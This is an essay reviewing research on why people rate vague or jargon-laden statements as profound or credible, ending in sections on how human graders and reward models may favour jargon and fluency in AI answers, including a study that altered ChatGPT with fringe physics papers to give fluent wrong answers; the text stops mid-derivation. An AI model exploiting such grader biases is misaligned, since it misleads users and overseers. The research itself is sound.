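Pennycook and colleagues compare generosity to the Barnum effect, people's readiness to accept vague descriptions of themselves. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, which he had assembled from an astrology book, and told them it was based on a test they had taken. Every student accepted at least eight of its 13 statements. One statement, that the reader has a great need for other people to like and admire them, is true of many people. The students were wrong to think the sketch was written specifically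 about them, but they may have been right to accept many of its statements. Readers who accept random sentences can be right in this way only if the sentences mean something.

### Whether readers can find real meaning

Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, argues that some randomly generated statements do mean something. He read one of them, "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting, and kept thinking about it after he told her that a computer had written it. Dalton explains that in Buddhism "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and that contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He thinks people should spend minutes or even days with such a sentence before anyone judges its worth. However, he could find no meaning in a statement that promised access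 to "the quantum soup itself".

In *It's still bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied that they had followed Frankfurt in defining bullshit by how someone produces a statement, whatever readers make of it. They agreed that people can find meaning in random sentences and said their study had assumed this. They argued that Dalton's point would undermine their method only if random sentences were as likely to seem meaningful as sentences written to mean something. The higher ratings for the quotations show that the random sentences were less likely to seem meaningful.

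This settles what to call the statements, but not whether people are wrong to rate them as profound. In 2015 the team had asked what might lead people to do so "erroneously". Frankfurt's definition allows bullshit to be true or meaningful, so it gives no reason to call a high rating an error. Calling it an error requires Cohen's definition, and Dalton's Buddhist reading suggests that "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" may not meet that definition. The sentence about quantum soup is more likely to meet it.

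In a new analysis for the reply, Pennycook's team compared the five random statements from Study 2 with the highest average ratings and the five with the lowest. If thoughtful readers were finding real meaning, good reasoners should be less inclined to mark down the top five, where meaning is presumably easiest to find. But performance on the reasoning problems correlated more negatively with ratings of the top five (−0.36) than with ratings of the bottom five (−0.23), the opposite of what Dalton's view seems to imply.

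This is weak evidence against Dalton. Other measures in the same analysis point the other way. Literal reading of metaphors, for example, correlated less strongly with ratings of the top five (0.38) than of the bottom five (0.47). The top five may also have scored well because they sound better rather than because they are easier to make sense of. Pennycook and colleagues raise the possibility that reflective people do find meaning in these statements but realise that they supplied it themselves. They would then have no reason to credit the statements for it.

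### Replications

Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020), in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, found much the same pattern when they gave the original scale to 1,948 Americans, whose average rating was 2.75. People who said they trust their intuition gave higher ratings (r = 0.39, compared with 0.30 in Pennycook's Study 2). People who said they enjoy thinking did not give significantly lower ratings, as in the earlier study.

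Evans and colleagues describe several other replications. Čavojová, Brezina and Jurkovič (2020) wrote empty statements about everyday subjects such as health, relationships and economics. Ratings of these statements correlated at about 0.60 with ratings of the New Age ones, and both correlated positively with paranormal and conspiracy beliefs. Studies in the United States and Sweden found that conservatives, especially social conservatives, rate the New Age statements as more profound. Evans and colleagues found the same (r = 0.29 for social conservatism).

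These replications make it fairly certain that some people consistently rate nonsense higher than others do, and that these people differ from others in predictable ways. The replications are weaker evidence that these people are bad at telling nonsense from sense.

### Physical laws with random words

Evans and colleagues also tested whether the people who accept New Age nonsense accept scientific nonsense. They replaced the central words of ten physical laws with random ones from a physics glossary. One of the resulting statements refers to "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Participants rated how truthful each statement was from 1 to 5. In two of the three studies, they also rated ten real laws, including a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

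The real laws averaged 3.01 and the nonsense 2.75, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. This is a fairer test of whether people can tell sense from nonsense than the one with motivational quotations, because the real laws and the nonsense have similar vocabulary and the same form. But Evans and colleagues acknowledge that few participants could have known whether the real laws were true. A rating near the middle of the scale may often have meant that the person had no idea.

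People's ratings of the two kinds of nonsense had a correlation of 0.60, so either rating accounts for about 36% of the variation in the other. The researchers had expected the ratings to be unrelated or even negatively correlated, on the theory that science and spirituality appeal to different people.

Acquiescence bias seems to explain little of this correlation. Evans and colleagues measured the bias with personality questions in one study, and it correlated only weakly with ratings of either kind of nonsense (0.18 and 0.16). Removing its influence would lower the correlation of 0.60 between the two sets of ratings by only about 0.01.

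Generosity toward physics in particular matters more. People who accepted the nonsense laws also tended to accept the real ones (r = 0.62), perhaps because they give any difficult physics the benefit of the doubt. The correlation between accepting the nonsense laws and finding the New Age statements profound falls to about 0.51 when ratings of the real laws are held constant, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Ratings of ten laws measure generosity imperfectly, so the true drop could be larger. Still, people who found the New Age statements profound were somewhat worse at telling real laws from fake ones (r = −0.29), which generosity alone would not explain.

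The two kinds of nonsense do appeal to slightly different people. Social conservatism and trust in intuition correlated more strongly with liking the New Age statements, and belief in the value of science correlated slightly more strongly with accepting the fake laws. That last correlation was only 0.12, and people who valued science also rated the real laws higher. They seem to have trusted anything that sounded like physics a little more, without being any worse at telling real laws from fake ones.

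General knowledge of science gave little protection against the fake laws. In the third study, 1,040 people took a seven-question true-or-false quiz, and their scores were not significantly related to their ratings of the laws. But the quiz was easy, with items such as "The center of the Earth is very hot", and people could answer such questions correctly without knowing enough physics to object to a stiff photon. A physicist would presumably object at once, but Evans and colleagues did not test physicists.

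### Corporate language

In *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale*, Littrell (2026) applies the same idea to business language that strings buzzwords together without saying anything definite. His four studies included more than 1,000 workers in the United States and Canada, according to The Washington Times (2026). He distinguishes this language from legitimate professional terms, which can help colleagues communicate clearly and work together.

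Workers who were more receptive to the empty statements scored lower on analytic thinking, fluid intelligence and measures of decision-making at work. Littrell also distinguishes receptivity from a general liking for corporate speech. Without this distinction, someone who likes all corporate language, sensible or not, would look like someone who cannot spot the empty kind. However, these results are correlations. Poor reasoning could lead a manager both to admire an empty memo and to make bad decisions, in which case teaching the manager to spot empty memos might not improve the decisions.

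### The guru effect

In all these experiments, people judged statements without knowing who had made them, but outside the laboratory they usually know. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the anthropologist Dan Sperber observes that people normally regard obscure writing as a fault but often treat it as a sign of depth when it comes from an intellectual they admire. He explains this partly by how individuals interpret people they trust and partly by how many such readers influence one another.

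A reader who has some reason to trust an author, such as a teacher's recommendation, expects the text to be worth the effort. If the text is obscure, this reader will tend to assume that it has a meaning they have failed to grasp, much as some of Dr. Fox's listeners apparently decided that they had missed part of his argument. The reader may even suppose that the author would have put a simple idea plainly, so an idea this hard to express must be deep. With an unknown author, the reader might instead blame the writing, as Oppenheimer's students seemed to do when they read essays full of long words.

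A reader who expects an author to be profound looks for an interpretation that fits that expectation. Because of confirmation bias, the reader notices whatever supports it and passes over what doesn't. The author then gets credit for an idea that the reader may have supplied, and a reader who finds no good interpretation can still conclude that the text is too deep for them.

Finally, readers tell other people how impressed they were. Newcomers take this admiration as a further reason to trust the author, become admirers in the same way, and tell others. The author's reputation can then keep growing even if none of the admirers has understood the text, which Sperber calls a runaway process. Newcomers treat existing admirers as independent witnesses, but those admirers are more like Goldman's disciples, whose agreement adds no evidence.

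Sperber's account makes two predictions about individual readers. First, they should think more of an obscure statement when they trust its source. Second, they should think more of a trusted source's statement when it is obscure than when it is clear. Only the second implies that obscurity helps. Testing it requires at least one clear text and one obscure text from a source readers admire.

### The same nonsense from a scientist and a guru

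The largest relevant experiment, reported in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (2022), tests the prediction about trust. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two pieces of nonsense from the New Age generator that Pennycook's team had used. ScienceAlert reproduces one of them, which includes the sentence "Turbulence is born in the gap where transformation has been excluded."

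Each participant read one text attributed to a fictitious authority on particle physics and the other attributed to a fictitious spiritual authority. The physicist appeared in an old-fashioned suit in front of a blackboard covered in equations, and the guru in robes against a purple galaxy. The researchers varied which text and which of two names went with each man, so neither the texts nor the names could explain the results. Participants rated how credible and how important each statement was on seven-point scales.

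Participants rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on average, and rated the scientist's higher in all 24 countries. The researchers had expected no overall difference, because they thought that religious people would favour the guru. Religious people also favoured the scientist, but by a smaller margin. According to the published estimates, someone two standard deviations more religious than average would rate the scientist about 0.28 points higher than the guru.

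The difference was slightly larger, at 0.83 points, when the researchers counted only the first statement each person read, so the preference does not depend on seeing both men. The texts were in New Age language, which suits a spiritual leader better than a particle physicist, so participants apparently gave more weight to the man's profession than to whether he sounded like a member of it. But the photographs and backgrounds also differed, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the profession alone.

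About 76% of participants rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. These figures may overstate people's gullibility. The median rating was the midpoint, which Hoogeveen and colleagues think many people chose because they were unsure. Participants also had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. The researchers add that people who cannot make sense of a claim can reasonably rely on what they know about its source, and that scientists have often been right about things that sounded implausible, such as vaccination.

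The experiment therefore supports the part of Sperber's account that concerns trust. It does not show that obscurity helped the scientist, because it did not include a clear statement from him for comparison. He might have scored far higher with a plain statement about particles. The experiment also had no version without a named source, so the scientist may have gained credibility, the guru may have lost it, or both. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention another study in which people found nonsense more profound when it was attributed to someone such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama than when it was attributed to no one. This suggests that an admired source can raise ratings, but that study didn't test a clear text either.

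Oppenheimer's experiment with Descartes comes closer to testing whether obscurity helps. If his students regarded Descartes as a guru, Sperber's account would predict higher ratings after the difficult translation, but the ratings were lower. That evidence was weak, however, and a difficult translation of Descartes still makes sense, while Sperber's account concerns readers who can't make sense of a text and blame themselves.

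The runaway growth of a reputation is harder to study because it depends on readers seeing how earlier readers reacted. Working alone, each of Hoogeveen's participants judged two fictional strangers. They knew nothing about either man's followers and could not add to their number.

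## Technical language as evidence of expertise

Hoogeveen's participants knew whether the writer was a physicist or a guru. Readers often don't know a writer's background and judge competence from the language. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon makes people think a source has more expertise, although that impression alone could not explain why jargon made circular explanations more satisfying. Whether the impression is reasonable depends on how often people who use technical language well are competent.

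There is a good case for trusting technical language as evidence of expertise. Anyone can copy a word like "hydrolysis", but it normally takes years of study, or of work among specialists, to use a field's vocabulary correctly in answer to unexpected questions. Someone who has spent those years has usually learned much else about the subject. *Ethnoscientific expertise and knowledge specialisation in 55 traditional cultures* describes a similar argument by the economist Michael Spence, that credentials can show an employer which job candidates are competent because competent people can acquire them more easily. Fluency can work the same way if an incompetent speaker would have to learn most of the subject to fake it.

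Bayes' rule gives the probability that a speaker is competent, given that they are fluent:

P(competent | fluent) = P(fluent | competent) × P(competent) / P(fluent)

Here P(fluent) counts all fluent speakers, competent or not. The table works through two cases with invented numbers.

| | Fluency is hard to fake | Fluency costs nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent speakers who are fluent | 80% | 95% |
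| Incompetent speakers who are fluent | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of competence before the speaker talks | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of competence if the speaker is fluent | 80% | 51% |
| Chance of competence if the speaker is not fluent | 20% | 33% |

When fluency is hard to fake, the chance that a fluent speaker is competent is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 80%. How much fluency should change a listener's mind depends on the ratio between the top two rows. Competent speakers are four times as likely as incompetent ones to be fluent when fluency is hard to fake, but only about 1.06 times as likely when it is easy to fake, so fluent speech should hardly change a listener's mind in the second case. Clumsy speech is still fairly informative there, because it lowers the chance of competence from 50% to 33%.

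The share of speakers who are competent also matters. If only one in ten were competent, hearing a fluent speaker would raise the probability of competence to just 31%, even if fluency were hard to fake. Competent people also make mistakes. Suppose that half of speakers are competent, that competent people answer correctly 90% of the time and incompetent people 30% of the time, and that fluency is related to correctness only through competence. Hearing a fluent speaker then raises the probability of a correct answer from 60% to 78% if fluency is hard to fake, and to 61% if it is easy to fake.

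### A sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, tested whether someone can be fluent in a science without being able to do it. He had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime) since 1972, and from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over meals. He could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus, as he explains in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016).

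A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins, a sociologist, and another physicist each answered. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist's. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. Giles reported the test in Nature in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", but Collins insists that it was not a hoax. According to UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006), he told Nature that the results show outsiders can develop a kind of expertise in a scientific field.

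Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call this kind interactional expertise, a command of a specialism's language acquired through long conversation with specialists. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the specialists' work and add to it. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a person can understand a practice through its language alone, well enough to make technical judgments about it. They suggest that, in principle, no test involving only language could distinguish such a person from a practitioner, though they call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which blind people pretended to be sighted and sighted people pretended to be blind. The blind people did much better. Collins attributes this to blind people having spent their lives talking with sighted people, while few sighted people have spent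 much time talking with blind people.

Whether Collins's success counts against trusting fluency depends on what the listener wants. He had spent years acquiring his fluency, and someone who only wanted sensible answers to those seven questions would have been right to trust him. But an employer who hired him to build a detector would have made a bad mistake.

The test was also narrow because its rules excluded mathematical questions. A reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* thought such questions would easily have exposed a sociologist. Collins and Evans had anticipated this objection, arguing that physicists do not use mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers. But an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work.

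Collins ran a larger version in 2015, partly to see how far his expertise had faded. Nine people answered eight new questions, and the markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32. The other physicists in the table were astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the specialists.

| Who answered | Marked by four specialists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
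| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists clearly separated Collins and their own colleagues from everyone else. The social scientists in the last column gave all four groups about the same score, so for them the answers carried almost no information about who knew the subject. The probabilities in Bayes' rule therefore depend on the listener as well as the speaker. Outsiders may notice only that a term is technical and miss a slight misuse that a specialist can catch. Collins concludes that the public is "very easy to fool", but two markers are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

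Two physicists from another university later marked the answers. One gave every group between 17 and 19. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins finds this puzzling and suspects that the second marker may have reacted to style. If so, style may have helped that marker identify the practitioners, but it also led the marker to underrate Collins's answers.

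The new test also showed that people can remain fluent in a field after their knowledge of it is out of date. Collins thought the physicists had given the wrong answer when asked why a detector might be built underground. He believed the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of the air as the wind moves it. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but specialists now worried more about tiny ripples in the ground. They still gave his answers 25 points overall.

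Fluent technical writing can be a poor guide even when a real specialist wrote it. In 1996 Joe Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his claimed detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else in the field had read it. Other physicists ignored the paper because Weber had lost so much credibility, though Collins says that to outsiders it looks like a possible Nobel-winning contribution. Nearly twenty years later, it passed the automatic screening that the preprint server arXiv uses for new submissions. The physicists had relied on what they knew about Weber, which an outsider could not have learned from the paper's language.

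### Jargon and status

A listener may also be impressed by how much technical language someone uses, which depends partly on the speaker's motives. Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020) found that people of lower status use more jargon in place of more accessible words.

*People use jargon to make up for their low standing in a group* (Warren, 2020) describes an experiment in which MBA students entered a competition to pitch a start-up and chose between two descriptions of it. One description included the phrase "a first mover advantage", while the other said the same thing in ordinary English. Students had relatively low status if they believed they were competing with recent graduates who had already founded companies, and relatively high status if they believed they were competing with undergraduates. The version with jargon was chosen by 41% of the low-status students and 29% of the high-status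 ones.

In another experiment, participants played researchers answering questions about their work in an online chat. They had a description that gave both technical terms and their plain equivalents, such as "bi-pedal locomotion" and "walking on two legs". Those playing researchers from a small community college who were looked down upon in their field used significantly more jargon than those playing respected researchers at an Ivy League university. In further experiments, people with low status thought more about how the audience would judge them, which could explain why they used more jargon.

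The researchers also examined the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses. According to Columbia Business School, authors at lower-ranked universities used more complex language and more acronyms. This suggests the pattern exists outside the laboratory, though a university's rank is at best a rough guide to what an individual student knows.

The researchers assigned status in these experiments, so the high-status and low-status groups should have been about equally competent. All the participants also had the jargon in front of them. The results therefore show why people who can use either style choose one of them, but they don't show how often people who don't know a subject could use its vocabulary correctly. If low status went with low competence, the results would make jargon evidence against a speaker. Suppose that competent students chose jargon 29% of the time, like the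 high-status group, and incompetent students 41% of the time, like the low-status group. A listener who initially gave a student a 50% chance of being competent would, after the student chose jargon, lower that to 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.41), or 41%.

Warren points out that the experiments do not show whether the jargon has the intended effect on an audience. That may also depend on the speaker's status. Brown told Columbia Business School that, in the team's other research, people were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when they came from a low-status speaker. If so, jargon may help low-status speakers the least, even though they have the strongest motive to use it.

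### Convincing explanations of concepts that do not exist

A speaker can also invent an explanation. Turpin and colleagues (2021, *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence*) tested who does this well in two studies with 1,017 participants. They showed undergraduates ten concepts and asked how well they knew each. Six were real, such as general relativity, and four were made up ("subjunctive scaling", "declarative fraction", "genetic autonomy" and "neural acceptance"). Some students then wrote the most convincing explanation they could of each concept. The instructions were to "be creative" if they did not know a concept and not to worry about the truth (quoted in Dolan, 2021, *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence*).

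Other students rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations of the made-up concepts were. Writers whose explanations were rated higher tended to score higher on a vocabulary test and on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. Turpin and colleagues call these associations modest. In the second study, the raters also judged the more convincing writers to be more intelligent. This may be partly a halo effect, since a rater who enjoyed an explanation could easily have thought better of its writer.

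The raters were therefore partly right, because a convincing invented explanation was some evidence that its writer was intelligent. But it was no evidence that the writer knew anything about subjunctive scaling, which does not exist. A listener can correctly infer that a speaker is clever, then wrongly conclude from this that what they say is true. People easily confuse the two inferences in ordinary conversation, because clever people often do know more about the subjects they discuss.

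Turpin and colleagues propose that people may have evolved the ability to produce convincing nonsense partly as a low-effort way to impress others. *Bullshit and Intelligence* (2021) offers the simpler explanation that general intelligence helps people put together a persuasive account of anything, but the correlations are consistent with both explanations.

Students who were willing to bluff by claiming to know the made-up concepts, however, tended to score lower on both intelligence tests and were no better than others at inventing explanations. *Bullshitting as a signal of intelligence* (2021), an economist's commentary on the research, points out that this fits poorly with the idea of a signal, because one would expect the people who are best at sending it to be the most willing. The finding also limits what the experiment implies about ordinary life. The experimenters asked the writers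 to invent explanations whether or not they normally would. Outside a laboratory, people choose whether to bluff, and those who do may be less intelligent on average than the writers in the study.

### When testimony is too hard to follow

Jurors usually learn something about a technical witness before the testimony begins. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested whether jurors rely on this information more when the language is difficult. Their 54 mock jurors watched an hour-long video of a fictional trial and gave verdicts without discussing the case. A worker claimed that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. Both sides agreed that he had been exposed to the chemicals, so they disputed only whether the exposure had caused his illness. Each side called one scientist.

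The researchers varied the credentials of the plaintiff's expert and whether his testimony was technical or plain. He either had degrees from prestigious universities, taught at a similar one, edited a journal and had published 45 articles on cancer, or had studied at little-known institutions, taught at a large state university and had published far less. In the technical version of his testimony, for example, he reported "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy" in animals exposed to PCBs, while in the plain version he said that they had developed liver disease and diseases of the immune system. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions, which were about equally long, conveyed equivalent information. The defence expert always had strong credentials and used technical language.

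| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors | Voted for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical language, strong credentials | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, moderate credentials | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, moderate credentials | 12 | 83% | 70% |

When the expert spoke technically, strong credentials raised the jurors' average estimate by 47 points. When he spoke plainly, the expert with moderate credentials did somewhat better, but that difference could have been due to chance. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors judge testimony by its content if they can follow it, and otherwise by the witness's credentials.

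The estimates are better evidence than the verdicts. For technical testimony, the paper reports a p-value of 0.001 for the effect of credentials on verdicts. But the percentages correspond to 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, and the usual test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.18. The experiment was also smaller than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned 19 groups of jurors, not individual jurors, to the four conditions.

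A comprehension test also gave no evidence that the technical language stopped jurors from following the testimony. The jurors answered ten true-or-false questions about the trial, nine of them on the experts' evidence, and got 7.3 right on average. Those who had heard the technical version did about as well as the others, though the test may have been too easy to detect a difference.

Credentials alone also cannot explain why the jurors became almost certain when the expert had strong credentials and spoke technically. The defence expert in that condition was equally qualified and equally technical, so jurors who relied only on credentials should have found the two evenly matched, unless something else in the case favoured the plaintiff. But when the same eminent expert said the same things plainly, the average estimate was only 53%.

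This last comparison bears on Sperber's guru effect, which predicts that people will think more of a trusted source's statement when it is obscure. Technical language raised the average estimate for the eminent expert by 43 points, a statistically significant difference. It lowered the estimate for the expert with moderate credentials by 20 points, but not significantly. However, Cooper and colleagues had not predicted that technical language would help the eminent expert, and the two groups contained only 26 jurors in total. They speculate that jurors expect an eminent professor to speak technically and react badly when he does not. If so, the difference may come from the plain version lowering his credibility rather than the technical version raising it.

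Later experiments found that jurors also consider a witness's motives. In *The "Hired Gun" Effect*, mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who testified often for high fees, and this distrust was most likely when the testimony was complex. Goldman counts both credentials and interests as evidence novices can use, so relying on them when testimony is hard to assess is sensible in principle. If the jurors in the PCB trial made a mistake, it was in how much weight they gave this evidence.

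### Fluency in text from language models

Technical language is evidence of competence only if it is harder for incompetent people to produce than for experts. Language models weaken this connection because they can use correct terminology as easily in a wrong answer as in a right one. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that people expect experts to be fluent, have few other reliable signs of expertise, and have never before encountered a machine that could imitate an expert so well.

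To demonstrate the problem, the researchers set up two altered versions of ChatGPT using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. Without retraining the model, they gave each version ten papers from viXra, a repository for views outside mainstream physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic. One version answered questions about the fine structure constant, a number in atomic physics that experiments can measure but no accepted theory can predict.

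One question was whether the constant can be derived from the most efficient way to pack objects together. A physicist answered that there is no known connection, while the altered version of ChatGPT answered yes and described constructions based on spheres and lattices. Two physicists scored the answers to this and three other questions about the constant for correctness. They gave the altered version's answers 0 or 1 out of ten and ordinary ChatGPT's between 6 and 10. Collins and colleagues describe the altered version's answers as fluent and detailed, and see no reason why non-specialists would not find them convincing. But they did not test this on non-specialists, and the errors came from deliberate manipulation.

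Unaltered models also wrote fluently about impossible things. The team asked several to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, an American gravitational-wave observatory, of a neutron star with ten times the mass of the sun orbiting a black hole a hundred times heavier. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models identified this error. None identified the other error, that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole. The errors were in the prompt, which took expertise to devise, so the test does not show how often models go wrong on ordinary questions.

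Collins and colleagues concede that models' answers on science probably reflect mainstream views most of the time, because mainstream science dominates the technical text on the internet. If so, readers who trust a fluent answer from a model will usually be right because the model is usually right. The fluency of a particular answer might add very little evidence that it is correct. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are correct, and that 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones are fluent (all three numbers are invented). A fluent answer then has a 90.5% chance of being correct, barely more than the 90% chance for an answer the reader knows nothing about.

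Fluency and accuracy may still be somewhat connected. A model trained on very little text about an obscure subject may both misuse the terms and get the facts wrong, so a reader who notices a misused term has good reason to doubt the answer. If only 70% of the wrong answers were fluent, a fluent answer would have a 92% chance of being correct, and a non-fluent one a 60% chance. But to use this difference, a reader would have to recognise the misused terms, which the social scientists who gave everyone the same marks in Collins's test apparently could not do.

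## What these studies predict about people who grade technical AI answers

None of the laypeople in these experiments graded answers from an AI system. Applying the results to graders requires four assumptions: that graders working beyond their competence resemble the people in the experiments, that AI answers contain the same surface cues as the texts those people read, that graders answer questions similar to the ones the psychologists asked, and that training makes AI systems produce more of whatever graders score highly.

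### Graders and experimental participants

Some graders rate answers in subjects they don't know. In December 2024, Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reported that new guidelines told contractors rating answers from Gemini, Google's AI model, not to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked. The contractors, who worked for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic, had previously been free to skip such questions, such as a niche one about cardiology. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a Google rater who told the Guardian that she was pressured to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

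The main objection is that people who grade for a living get practice and guidelines and can often look things up, while most participants in the experiments rated only a few explanations. Companies also hire specialists, and specialists in the 2008 neuroscience experiments were not impressed by irrelevant sentences about the brain. The argument therefore applies only to people who grade outside their field and do not check the answers.

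Many participants also had nothing to gain from being accurate. Cruz and Lombrozo paid participants 70 cents for about four minutes' work, and Weisberg and colleagues paid 20 cents or gave course credit in their 2015 experiments, regardless of the answers people gave. GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism, but an hourly wage doesn't reward accuracy either unless somebody checks the ratings. Pressure to hurry also discourages careful reading.

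Rewarding graders for accuracy can only prevent mistakes they could avoid by trying harder. A grader who rereads a circular explanation may notice that it gives no cause, but rereading will not reveal that a melting point is wrong. Paying graders more for accuracy might therefore remove much of the effect found with circular explanations but do little to help them catch factual errors.

### Circular explanations and detailed errors

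AI answers can contain the same surface cues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) list five features they often see in AI text: jargon, length, list formatting, flattery and vagueness. In their example of jargon, a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Earlier studies reviewed by Weisberg and colleagues (2018) found that people also like explanations that are longer, name more causes, or attach an empty label to the phenomenon.

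The strongest objection to applying this psychology to graders is that most of the experiments used circular or empty text, while a wrong answer from a current AI system is more likely to be detailed and false. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying but had no such effect on complete ones. A detailed false answer looks complete to a layperson because it gives steps from cause to effect and has no obvious gap. If jargon works by seeming to fill gaps, it should do little to make such an answer more satisfying.

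Jargon might still help a false answer by hiding an error that a layperson could have caught. Suppose an AI system wrongly explains that some sweets flash when crushed because the crystals get hot enough to glow. A reader might doubt this plain wording, since crushed sweets don't feel hot. The same reader might accept "incandescent emission from localised lattice excitation" without noticing that the claim is about heat.

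The experiments did not test this possibility. Cruz and Lombrozo used complete explanations that were meant to be correct, and suggest that readers may have judged them by their plausibility or the detail of the mechanism. A false answer can be just as detailed, and readers may need to understand its words to judge whether it is plausible. The fake physical laws that Evans and colleagues wrote are more like detailed false answers, and people rated them only slightly less truthful than real laws. But both the fake and real laws were full of physics terms, so the experiment could not show whether plain wording would have helped people tell them apart.

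### The questions graders answer

Psychologists usually asked how satisfying or good an explanation was. Developers often ask graders something similarly broad, such as which of two answers is better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many grading protocols don't fully specify the criteria, especially when the graders are experts. The developers expect the reward model to learn the criteria from the graders' choices. The paper adds that even experts can be lazy or rely on shortcuts when they judge citation quality.

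A broad question leaves graders to decide what matters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, graders judge it by whichever aspect stands out. Time pressure can push them towards superficial features, and graders who must choose when unsure may record preferences they do not have. The paper recommends rating each quality separately and letting graders answer "cannot judge". Marsh and Ware's reanalysis of the Dr. Fox data supports separate ratings, because a single total had hidden the difference between liking a lecturer's enthusiasm and thinking him knowledgeable.

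However, some developers ask much narrower questions. Experts had written rubrics for the legal tasks in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). These rubrics award points for particular elements of an answer and deduct points for fabrications or irrelevant material. Grading this way is very different from answering "How satisfying did you find this explanation?", and irrelevant neuroscience had little effect when people said whether they agreed with a claim. If graders mostly answer questions about specific facts, the results on satisfaction may not apply to them.

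But a rubric helps only if the grader can apply it. Someone who doesn't know the law cannot tell whether an answer states the correct legal test, even if the rubric lists that as a criterion. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence of halo effects in rubric scoring, where a rater's overall impression influences the scores for individual criteria. Technical wording could therefore affect even the score for accuracy.

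### From ratings to training

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined graders' preferences in 2,500 examples from a collection used to train several reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. Under the usual formula for reward models, a preference of 54.4% corresponds to a score advantage of ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18 points. This advantage is small, and the jargon may not have caused it, because the answers with jargon could have been better in other ways.

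The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest of the content similar. Across the five features, the strength of a feature correlated at 0.36 with reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's. The reward models therefore seem to have learned a stronger preference than people showed when the feature was isolated. This supports the premise that training can amplify a pattern in ratings. It also weakens the argument from psychology, because the pattern may start as a coincidence in the data rather than because graders like technical words.

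Developers can also interrupt the process. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse. This reduced the share of cases in which the models disagreed with most human judges from 39.4% to 32.5%. Google told the Guardian that its raters' ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Ratings used only for measurement can still matter if a company uses them to decide which of two versions to release.

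### How selection magnifies a small bias

A simple model shows what happens when a developer repeatedly keeps the answers that graders like. It is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any AI system. Suppose that the rating of an answer is

rating = a × quality + b × jargon + noise

Quality, jargon and noise are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The grader responds to quality with strength a and to jargon with strength b. The developer generates 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest rating.

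Because the three parts are independent, the variance of the rating is a² + b² + 1. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning rating averages about 1.77 × √(a² + b² + 1).

The next step is to work out how much quality to expect from an answer with a high rating. The covariance between quality and the rating is a, so each extra point of rating predicts a / (a² + b² + 1) points of quality. Multiplying this by the average winning rating gives the gain in quality, and the same reasoning gives the gain in jargon:

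gain in quality = 1.77 × a / √(a² + b² + 1)

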